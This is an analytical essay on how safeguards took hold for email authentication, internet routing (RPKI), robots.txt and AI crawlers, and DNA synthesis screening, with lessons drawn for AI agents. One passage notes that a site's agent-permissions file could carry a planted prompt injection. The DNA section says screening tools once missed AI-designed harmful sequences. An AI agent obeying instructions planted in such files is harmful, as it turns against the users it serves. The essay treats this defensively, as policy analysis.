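In 2022 Gmail began to require some form of authentication on every message. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users then fell by 75%. It also announced stricter rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo adopted similar ones. From February 2024, these bulk senders had to authenticate their mail, publish a DMARC policy, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages.

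Google phased in the penalties. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* reports that Gmail first returned temporary errors on a small share of the offending messages so that senders could find and fix their mistakes. It planned to start rejecting messages gradually from April 2024. Microsoft began enforcing its own rules on its consumer mailboxes in May 2025, according to the email security company Proofpoint. Gmail stepped up its rejections that November.

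These companies could enforce a rule because businesses need their email to reach customers' inboxes. No company had that leverage in 1982, and email became easier to fix partly because it became more concentrated. In 2016, by Berezin's count, 44.6% of popular domains with mail service still ran their own mail servers. By July 2026 that share had fallen to 22.4%, and Google and Microsoft together received mail for 38.6%.

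Senders reacted quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, also cites figures that Google gave to Forbes, including a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. If both figures describe the same fall, the annual total dropped from about 408 billion to 143 billion. Validity's *Yahoo's Take on Key Email Developments in 2024* reports that Yahoo saw a 70% increase in the use of authentication.

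These changes are large, but the figures measure compliance, not how many fewer people lost money to fraud. Unauthenticated mail falls when forgers give up, but it also falls when legitimate companies set up their authentication records or spammers authenticate their own domains.

The effect on DMARC policies was weaker still. Berezin found a clear jump in the number of domains publishing a policy around the time of the 2024 rules. But in July 2026, about 215,000 domains, or 46.9% of those with a policy, fully enforced it by asking providers to quarantine or reject every failing message. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in the previous 30 days. About 91,000 domains, a fifth of those with a policy, published only "none", with no address for reports of forgeries. Google and Yahoo had asked bulk senders to have a policy and accepted "none", which is why many senders went no further.

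According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), DMARC joined the IETF's Standards Track on 20 May 2026, more than two years after Google and Yahoo made it compulsory for bulk senders.

Nobody seems to have estimated the total cost of adding identity checks to email. Senders' technical staff did much of the work, and small operators now have to satisfy filters that suit the largest providers. Berezin writes that anyone who sets up a new mail server in 2026 will struggle to get its mail accepted at scale. One reader who runs servers for family members replied that Gmail usually marked their mail as spam.

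### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A scammer who registers a domain that resembles the hotel's can publish a correct SPF list, sign every message and set a strict DMARC policy. These messages pass all three checks because they come from the domain in their From line. The checks can't show that the domain's owner is honest or that the guest has read the address carefully.

The first commenter under Google's post reported this problem. Someone had added one digit to their email address and was using the new address to request wire transfers in their name. No sender authentication would have caught this, because the impostor could have opened a real account with that address. Messages from stolen accounts also pass the checks, because those accounts are real.

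Authentication makes it possible to judge a domain by the mail it has sent. A complaint threshold of 0.3% is of little use if a spammer can send under anyone's name, but once mail is authenticated, complaints count against the right domain. The spammer can then buy another domain, so authentication works best against senders with a reputation to lose. Signed requests from AI agents have the same limit, because they can show which operator sent an agent but not whether its purpose is honest.

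### Routes without proof

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce the blocks of addresses they can reach. Neighbouring networks pass these announcements on, and routers use them to direct traffic. BGP dates from 1989 and doesn't require proof that a network is entitled to the addresses it announces. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block.

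On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom, under government orders to block YouTube inside Pakistan, announced a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. PCCW, the Hong Kong carrier that connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, passed the announcement on. YouTube was announcing a route to a range of 1,024 addresses that included those 256, but routers choose the route for the smaller range. Much of the world's YouTube traffic therefore went to Pakistan and never reached YouTube. The outage lasted about two hours, until PCCW stopped carrying the false route.

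Network operators had known about this weakness for over a decade. In 1997 a small American network accidentally announced routes to much of the internet and disrupted traffic widely. In 2000 researchers at BBN, an American research company, published Secure BGP, a protocol in which networks would sign every step of a route. It required a lot of computation from routers and helped little until many networks had joined, and operators didn't adopt it.

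A more modest remedy did spread. Since 2011 the regional registries that allocate internet addresses have offered the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). It lets the holder of an address block sign a statement naming the network allowed to announce the block and the smallest piece that network may announce separately. Other networks can then discard announcements that conflict with the statement. If YouTube had been able to sign such a statement in 2008, and PCCW had checked it, PCCW's routers could have dropped the Pakistani route automatically.

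Large intermediaries were again important. AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from its peers in 2019, and other big carriers followed, which made signing more worthwhile for everyone else. In May 2024, signed statements covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the internet's older address system, for the first time, according to the monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency. That was 16 years after the YouTube outage, and the share has probably grown since. But this share overstates how well routes are protected, because a signed statement only helps where networks discard the routes that contradict it.

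RPKI also verifies only which network may originate a route, so an attacker can still announce a false path that ends at the rightful network. Registry accounts have become a new target. In January 2024 an intruder got into Orange Spain's registry account, which had a weak password, and published false statements. Other networks then rejected Orange's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost service for several hours.

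### Could email have demanded proof from the start?

Email arguably succeeded because it required so little of its users. Anyone with a networked computer could run a mail server without a certificate or permission. Servers could also relay messages between places that had no direct connection, which mattered much more in the early 1980s than it does now. If every sender had needed to prove an identity, many of those systems might not have joined. X.400, a more elaborate rival that later added security features, lost to SMTP, though its complexity also put people off for other reasons.

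Proof of a message's origin wasn't really available in 1982, either. SPF and DKIM both depend on DNS, whose design wasn't published until 1983, and digital signatures were slow on the computers of the time. Liebowitz and Margolis would judge Postel's design by whether people knew of a better option that was worth its cost, and by that test it wasn't a mistake.

Leaving senders unverified was harder to excuse in the 1990s, when DNS was in wide use, abuse was growing, and far fewer mail servers would have needed to change than later. But Klensin (2026), in *A different look*, recounts that around 1992 the people who maintained SMTP decided to let servers add extensions to the existing protocol instead of starting a new one, so that old and new systems could keep exchanging mail. Safeguards added this way were optional. Klensin, who edited later versions of SMTP, now thinks that reliable confidentiality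 would need a separate protocol, because "we can't tweak our way out of that". Efforts to prevent forged senders face two of the same obstacles as confidentiality: a huge installed base, and decades of expectation that servers will deliver mail whenever possible.

The maintainers also had options between no identity and a strict one. An SPF list is a line of text that a domain's owner can publish without anyone's approval. It identifies only the domain, so an anonymous user of a large mail service stays anonymous. Asking for such a list in 1995 would have required very little work from most senders. It could have made forged addresses much rarer, though spammers could still have registered their own domains.

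## Robots.txt: a voluntary rule for automated visitors

Robots.txt, introduced in 1994, is a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Visitors can ignore the file, but the big search engines have followed it for about 30 years. Most of the large AI companies' training crawlers follow it too, but some services that fetch a page at a user's request don't.

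### An agreement between crawler authors

Web crawlers, programs that download pages by following links, first appeared in 1993. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes crawlers that swamped servers with rapid requests, downloaded the same files repeatedly or set off scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. After crawlers overwhelmed his own site, Martijn Koster proposed a rule for them, and on 30 June 1994 most crawler developers agreed on a version of it on a mailing list. Three days later, Koster wrote in *ANNOUNCE* (1994) that the developers of most crawlers in operation had already adopted the rule or promised to. The rule came after the first abuse, but early enough that one mailing list could reach most of the people who had to follow it.

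The file sits at a fixed address, /robots.txt, on each site. A hotel's might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A crawler should download this file first and look for a group of lines with its own name. GPTBot, which gathers training text for OpenAI, finds "Disallow: /" and leaves, because that rule covers every address that starts with a slash, which means the whole site. Any other crawler follows the group marked with an asterisk, so it can read everything except addresses that start with /booking/. Because a crawler with its own group ignores the general one, changing GPTBot's rule to "Disallow: /photos/" would let it read the booking pages, which the hotel's owner might not expect.

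Koster kept the format simple on purpose, and it required no changes to servers or browsers. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, Koster (1996) opposed most of the suggested extensions because even a tiny extra effort can stop people from adopting a rule. But Koster wanted any future version to become a formal standard, which took another 26 years. In the meantime, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), developers interpreted the protocol in somewhat different ways. Koster and three Google employees wrote RFC 9309, which the IETF published as a proposed standard in 2022. It settled details such as how long a crawler may rely on an old copy of the file (normally no more than 24 hours), but added no means of enforcement.

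### Why search engines obeyed

A search engine had little to gain from ignoring the file. Site owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent them, so they usually left their important pages open to crawlers. Many of the pages they blocked were useless to a search engine. One of the 1994 examples excludes an "infinite virtual URL space", where a crawler could follow links forever.

Ignoring robots.txt was also risky. A few companies ran most of the large crawlers, under names that site owners could recognise in their server logs. Owners could block a crawler that misbehaved, and a search engine that many sites blocked would have had worse results. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these companies with scrapers that want as much data as possible and often ignore the file.

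AI services have weakened the arrangement in which websites give crawlers access and get visitors in return. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) cites a Pew study in which people clicked a result on 8% of search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of those without one. It also cites Cloudflare data in which OpenAI's crawlers fetched 1,700 pages for every visitor they sent back, and Anthropic's fetched 73,000. These ratios include training crawlers, which don't send visitors, but sites still pay to serve them.

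Many site owners responded quickly. OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot in August 2023, and Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that the number of sites naming GPTBot in their robots.txt files rose from zero to almost 125,000 that month and 578,000 by November. Changing the file was easy, but many people didn't know about it or couldn't access it. In a survey for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), 59% of artists had never heard of robots.txt. The hosting service Squarespace had a single button for refusing AI crawlers, but only 17% of 293 artists whose websites used the service had pressed it.

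### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was about as simple as robots.txt, but most of the companies it was meant for ignored it. From 2011, browsers could add a short signal to every request to tell websites and advertisers that the user did not want to be tracked across the web. The W3C spent more than seven years trying to turn it into a standard and gave up in January 2019.

The main difference was in the incentives, because advertisers earned money from tracking and got nothing in return from users who asked not to be tracked. Users also can't easily tell which of dozens of advertisers has ignored their request, whereas a site owner can spot a crawler that ignores robots.txt in the server logs and block it.

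The companies and privacy groups involved in Do Not Track also never agreed on what counted as tracking, so incentives weren't the only problem. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its browser would send the signal by default, which let advertisers argue that it no longer expressed a user's choice. But a one-line request can work if there are penalties for ignoring it. Global Privacy Control, a later signal that works in almost the same way, has done better where the law supports it. California requires businesses to treat it as an opt-out from the sale of personal data, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about ignoring it.

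### Do AI crawlers comply?

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* tracked visits from September 2024 to March 2025 to two small websites built for the study, whose robots.txt files banned AI crawlers. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed the ban, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta use to gather data. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file.

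The researchers also asked AI assistants to visit the sites in November 2024. This time, ChatGPT's own fetcher and Meta's both read robots.txt and followed it. But of the 23 third-party crawlers behind apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never requested the file, and only one both read it properly and followed it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt file on one busy university website every two weeks. They first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then limited most of them to one folder, and finally told most of them to stay out. Under the ban, they measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt itself, which it was still allowed to read.

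| Crawler | Operator had promised to obey | 30-second wait | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

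Average compliance across all bot types fell from 62% for the 30-second wait to 26% for the full ban, and Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. But many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before they were asked to, so the 62% overstates how much they were obeying the rule. Applebot's 4% may be misleading too. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler when a file doesn't name Applebot, and the university had exempted Google's crawler from the ban. Applebot obeyed the rules on both sites built for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, neither of which exempted Google's crawler.

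Headless browsers, which software operates without a visible window, complied with the full ban in only 1% of requests. Many web agents use these browsers, but so do ordinary scrapers, and the logs don't separate the two.

The most recent academic test covered only fetches triggered by a user's question. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models about pages on two websites they controlled. They tagged each page's address to match requests in their logs to a company. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's never requested it. xAI's fetcher posed as an ordinary browser and used IP addresses on more than a thousand networks, so nobody could tell whether it had requested the file.

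Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI don't honour robots.txt, which goes slightly beyond their evidence. The researchers' own robots.txt files allowed every crawler, so the study didn't test whether a fetcher would obey a ban. Still, a fetcher that never reads the file can hardly follow its rules, unless it gets them from another of the company's crawlers.

OpenAI's fetcher had read robots.txt two years earlier, and the company changed its policy in between. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI removed language on 9 December 2025 indicating that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt.

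TollBit, a vendor that helps publishers track AI visitors and charge them, also reports bypasses of robots.txt, but it counts any request for a banned page as a bypass, even if the operator never promised to obey. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that, in TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached banned pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name. That is a share of sites, so a site with one request counts as much as one with thousands. Some of the requests may also have come from impostors, because any program can call itself ChatGPT-User.

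### A robot or a person's browser?

OpenAI argues that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to its ChatGPT-User fetcher because a person initiates the visits. Perplexity makes a similar argument about its own fetcher, while Anthropic says all its bots respect the file.

OpenAI has a good case for its view. Browsers also fetch pages for a person, and they don't consult robots.txt. People already use ad blockers, translators and screen readers to change how they read a page. The 1994 agreement was about programs that follow links through many pages, and RFC 9309 doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. If a hotel bans all bots to keep its text out of training data, an agent that obeys the ban can't read the cancellation policy aloud to a blind guest, and the hotel may lose a customer.

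Publishers can reply that a browser shows the page to the person who asked for it, whereas an AI service gives it to a model, and the person may see only a sentence or two. The service may also keep the page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. OpenAI reused its copy for about 30 minutes, and the other two gave outdated answers for a day or more after a page changed. xAI typically sent six requests per question, and no service waited when a server signalled it to slow down. Robots.txt was created partly in response to complaints about heavy, repeated requests.

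The browser comparison fits an agent that clicks through one hotel's website for one guest and then discards the page, but it fits poorly for a service that stores the page and serves it to strangers. Website operators can't see what happens to a page after they send it, so they can't apply different rules to the two uses. They may not know that the visitor is an agent. Amazon is suing Perplexity over a browser agent that identifies itself as ordinary Chrome.

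Some sites refuse to serve AI crawlers instead of relying on robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024. Only 2% of those that blocked them had also named them in robots.txt. Blocking is harder to ignore than a text file, but it's less precise. Google and Apple each use one crawler for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks either crawler to avoid training can also disappear from that company's search results.

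### AI preferences

The IETF's AI Preferences working group, which started in early 2025, wants site owners to be able to state how others may use a page, separately from who may fetch it. The IETF argues that these preferences should concern purposes, such as training a model, because almost every online service now uses AI somewhere. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) shows how an owner could add "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt or to the information a server sends with each page. The owner would then be asking AI companies not to train on the page, while still letting crawlers read it.

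The group has been slow to agree on the categories. It had aimed to submit its vocabulary for publication in August 2026, but Keller and Thomson (2026) were still revising the draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, in September. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that the group has nearly settled what "training" means and has mostly agreed on "search". It is still arguing about the use of pages to answer questions, the use most relevant to agents. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, adds that the group isn't trying to enforce preferences, authenticate crawlers or check whether anyone complies.

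On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed that sites address a robots.txt group to "__usage_ai-training", a name that no real crawler has to use. Existing software can read such a group, and site owners could write one entry instead of keeping a long list of crawlers up to date. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to support the proposal. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google intends to follow early that year.

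Kelley's proposal has no formal status at the IETF, but Cooper thinks support from these four companies could make it the de facto standard. The companies also have a reason to honour such signals that advertisers lacked with Do Not Track. Most of the largest American and European AI developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to following machine-readable preferences. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that from 1 March 2027 Microsoft will no longer treat two older page labels, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out, so site owners who rely on these labels will have to act to keep their protection.

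### Permissions for agents

Neither robots.txt nor the AI preferences drafts can specify which buttons an agent may press. In January 2026, Marro and colleagues proposed a file for this, agent-permissions.json. A hotel could use it to let agents check availability up to ten times an hour, but require a person's approval before they click "Book". The hotel could also add instructions in ordinary language, such as a ban on messaging other guests, and direct agents to an MCP service to use instead of the website.

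The software that controls an agent's browser can enforce the rule about the "Book" button by checking the file before each click. The file's written instructions work only if the model understands and follows them. They also give a malicious site another place to plant a prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text.

Like robots.txt, the file can't force agents to comply. Marro and colleagues expect it to suit hotels, shops and other sites that profit when an agent completes a task much better than sites that depend on advertising. Developers would support it to keep sites from blocking their agents, but that incentive is weak while sites can't reliably tell which agents follow the rules. Signed requests could help by showing who operates an agent. The January 2026 proposal came with a Python library that lets agents check the rules and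 a tool that writes the file for a site. Its creators think adoption depends on whether the makers of popular agent software turn the checks on by default.

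## DNA synthesis screening: safeguards before known misuse

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The technique was only a few years old and had harmed nobody as far as anyone knew. In 2009, companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen their orders and customers, again before any known attack using their products. By contrast, email and web crawlers got rules only after abuse had started.

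### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, researchers planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape from the laboratory and spread cancer. In a July 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Nobody could enforce this pause, but researchers generally kept to it until a conference seven months later.

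The conference replaced the pause with precautions that varied by risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) advised scientists to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead with ordinary laboratory precautions, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The statement advised postponing a few experiments until better containment existed.

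The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It could enforce them because it paid for much of the country's biological research and could withdraw a laboratory's grants. Private companies didn't have to comply, though many said they would.

The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Researchers had tested some of the feared hazards directly. In experiments published in 1979, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria hardly ever infected mice. Researchers had spent time and money on containment that turned out to be unnecessary, but the NIH could loosen the rules without new legislation, which seems to fit Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse.

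Historians have been more critical of Asilomar. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), described how a small group of scientists, many of whom wanted to use the technique, defined the problem as one of laboratory safety. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. At about that time, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The public also had little say in the meeting. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined it. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed in regulation but notes that its broader implications remain controversial.

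The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree within four days. But the resulting rule was meant to prevent accidents by honest scientists, and containment does nothing to stop someone who wants to release a pathogen.

### Checking orders for DNA

DNA synthesis companies make DNA molecules from genetic sequences that customers upload, then ship the molecules to them. Laboratories use this service to develop medicines and vaccines, among many other things. In 2002, researchers in New York made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that the service could also be dangerous. Their leader described the work as a warning about terrorism.

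*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the industry responded. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to check orders, began testing screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001, which didn't involve synthetic DNA. In June 2006 a Guardian journalist had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, after scientists helped choose one that was as harmless as possible. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common checks, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

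The companies then disagreed about how thorough the checks should be. A group of German firms drafted a code that required human experts to examine suspicious orders. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automated check against a list of worrying sequences that they would choose and update. The automated check was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Critics pointed out that many firms already did better, and the two manufacturers withdrew their proposal within months. That November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol also required expert review. The stricter standard perhaps prevailed because it was already common practice.

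The IGSC's member companies check both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any match. The company also confirms who the customer is and, for a sensitive order, asks what the DNA is for and whether the customer's institution does legitimate research. It can ask more questions or refuse the order, and it can report a suspicious request to the authorities. Members keep their records for eight years.

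Suppliers pay for screening and can pass the cost on to customers. Two non-profit projects now give away the software. Experts' time is the larger expense, and it takes up a growing share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. If expert review adds an average of $4 to the cost of an order, that is 2% of a $200 order but 10% once the price has fallen to $40. Suppliers that skip the review can therefore undercut those that don't. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls this a free-rider problem, because responsible suppliers bear the costs while the least careful ones limit how much protection anyone gets.

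The agreement was workable in 2009 because a handful of companies made most of the world's gene-length DNA, and all of them expected to suffer if anyone used mail-order DNA in an attack. Epstein and colleagues write that the founders of the 2006 consortium also wanted to prevent badly designed laws. Each company could start screening without waiting for customers to install anything or for rivals to change their systems, so screening was far easier to add than sender checks for email, which needed work by both senders and mailbox providers.

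The industry has since become less concentrated. Zakaria and colleagues report that public information shows screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Others may screen without advertising it. The 69 include many of the largest suppliers, so they probably handle much more than a tenth of orders. But an attacker can choose which supplier to use, just as an email forger can choose which domain to imitate, so the share of orders screened can overstate the protection.

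### Testing the suppliers

A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that most US suppliers followed the government's voluntary guidance. Later tests of whether the checks worked gave less reassuring results.

In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered DNA related to a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped it. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Zakaria and colleagues, by contrast, describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory.

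This disagreement affects what the result means. If suppliers believed that MIT biosecurity researchers were behind the orders, shipping them may have been reasonable, and they might have refused an unknown buyer. If they relied only on a made-up organisation's account of itself, their customer checks were weak. In either case, the test showed that a supplier's membership in a consortium didn't guarantee it would refuse the order.

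Another test examined only the screening software. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft, DNA suppliers and makers of screening tools reported that some tools failed to recognise harmful sequences designed with AI. After an update that the team helped to develop, the tools flagged all but 3% of these sequences. Developers could distribute the fix like any other software update. It doesn't help where a supplier doesn't screen orders, and even a perfect tool can't establish whether a customer is trustworthy.

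Interviews with 18 companies, published in 2024, showed that screening methods and sensitivity varied from company to company. The researchers attributed this to a lack of standardised oversight. For most of this period, no public authority had tested suppliers or set a standard they had to meet.

### From voluntary guidance to penalties

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft of its own guidance eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) became final in October 2010 and was voluntary. Officials wanted something easier to update than a law, and voluntary guidance didn't need a regulator, but the government took 13 years to update it. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) covered more kinds of genetic material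 and added research institutions and makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024. Under the framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers were to vouch for their own compliance, and nobody had finished a way to verify this when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

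The framework's main requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who weren't sure which rules still applied.

The replacement finally appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. According to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, verify screening tools and run its own tests of suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that HHS will maintain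 a public list of approved suppliers.

| Rule | Who must comply | Who checks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 | Nobody | No official check | Gave way to broader guidance in 2023 |
| US framework, 2024 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Suppliers vouch for themselves | Gave way to the 2026 policy |
| US national policy, 2026 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | NIST | Full force due in October 2027 |
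| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody | No official check | Still voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed in 2025 | All suppliers selling in the EU | National authorities | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The EU's proposal would go furthest. It would let authorities fine suppliers up to 5% of their annual global revenue, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The US policy applies to buyers with federal funding, so privately funded laboratories can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

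But the policy could affect other buyers too. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A foreign company that wants federally funded customers will have to screen their orders, and it may find it simpler to screen everyone's. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed making screening compulsory throughout the US market, and major American suppliers support such a law. It would stop careless competitors from undercutting them, though Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily.

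The policy also has practical weaknesses. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who is unsure whether NIST will get the money for its new duties. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the ones already in laboratories.

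The industry agreed on a norm before any known attack, but the first US policy with official tests and penalties came 17 years after the IGSC's founding. Mehta and Hopkins still describe the window for action as narrow, meaning that political support and technical readiness might not last. That is a different worry from lock-in. Suppliers can add or improve checks at almost any time, so the long delay left gaps in protection but didn't make screening much harder to introduce technically. Benchtop machines are the main exception, because each one sold without a check is another to replace or modify.

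### Can the same approach work for AI agents?

A supplier of synthetic DNA sees the whole order before making it and has to ship the product somewhere. To get a second batch, the customer must order again or have the skill and equipment to copy the first. By contrast, anyone who downloads an AI model can copy it almost for free and run it as an agent on their own computer, where no supplier sees the instructions they give it.

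Some of what agents do still passes through companies that can screen it, as DNA suppliers can screen orders. Most leading agents use models from three developers, which usually run the models on servers they control and can check requests or suspend accounts. Banks and card networks see payments, so if an agent tries to spend £900 on a hotel room, the bank can demand proof of who authorised it, even if the model runs on the customer's laptop. DNA screening is therefore a useful precedent for hosted models and payments, but a poor one for an agent that runs locally and only sends messages or looks for weaknesses in other computers.

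Benchtop DNA synthesisers resemble downloadable AI models because both move production away from the supplier. According to NTI, the new US policy requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A manufacturer can build this lock into the hardware and make it difficult to remove. A reliable lock is much harder to build into a model whose files users can edit, and it wouldn't affect copies already downloaded, just as the hardware lock doesn't affect older machines.

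DNA suppliers also have a better idea of what to look for. They can start with official lists of pathogens and toxins, although these don't settle every case. A US National Academies study concluded in 2010 that nobody could reliably predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous. Agent developers have no comparable list for most misuse. A request to open a bank account looks much the same whether it comes from a new customer or a fraudster, so an agent check would have to rely more on identity and past behaviour.

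Finally, competing DNA suppliers had more reason to cooperate without a law than agent developers do, because a single attack with synthetic DNA could damage all of them. An agent that makes fake bookings mostly hurts hotels and their guests, and may hardly affect its developer. Voluntary rules work less well when companies can gain by ignoring them, as with the AI fetchers that skip robots.txt.

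### Judging a safeguard when no attack occurs

No known attack has used synthetic DNA, and screening may be part of the reason. But it's also possible that hardly anyone has tried. Sceptics of the threat have long argued that turning DNA into a working pathogen takes practical skill that people can't learn from published instructions. An attacker may also have other ways to get a pathogen. Any of these explanations could account for the absence of attacks, so that absence alone can't establish that screening works.

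The absence of known attacks since 2009 is only weak evidence that screening works. Suppose attacks occur at random, averaging one every 50 years without screening, and that effective screening halves the rate. The chance of seeing none in those 17 years is then about 71% without effective screening and 84% with it. Someone who initially gave screening a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 54%.

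Epstein and colleagues describe three camps that disagree mainly about the size of the threat. One regards screening rules as largely symbolic because existing oversight already makes research laboratories safe. Another values screening partly because it protects suppliers from liability and helps keep the industry healthy. The third expects AI to enable more people to engineer pandemics and wants universal screening. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies for the UK and EU in which the benefits of screening exceed its costs, but such results depend on an assumed likelihood of attack, which the camps dispute.

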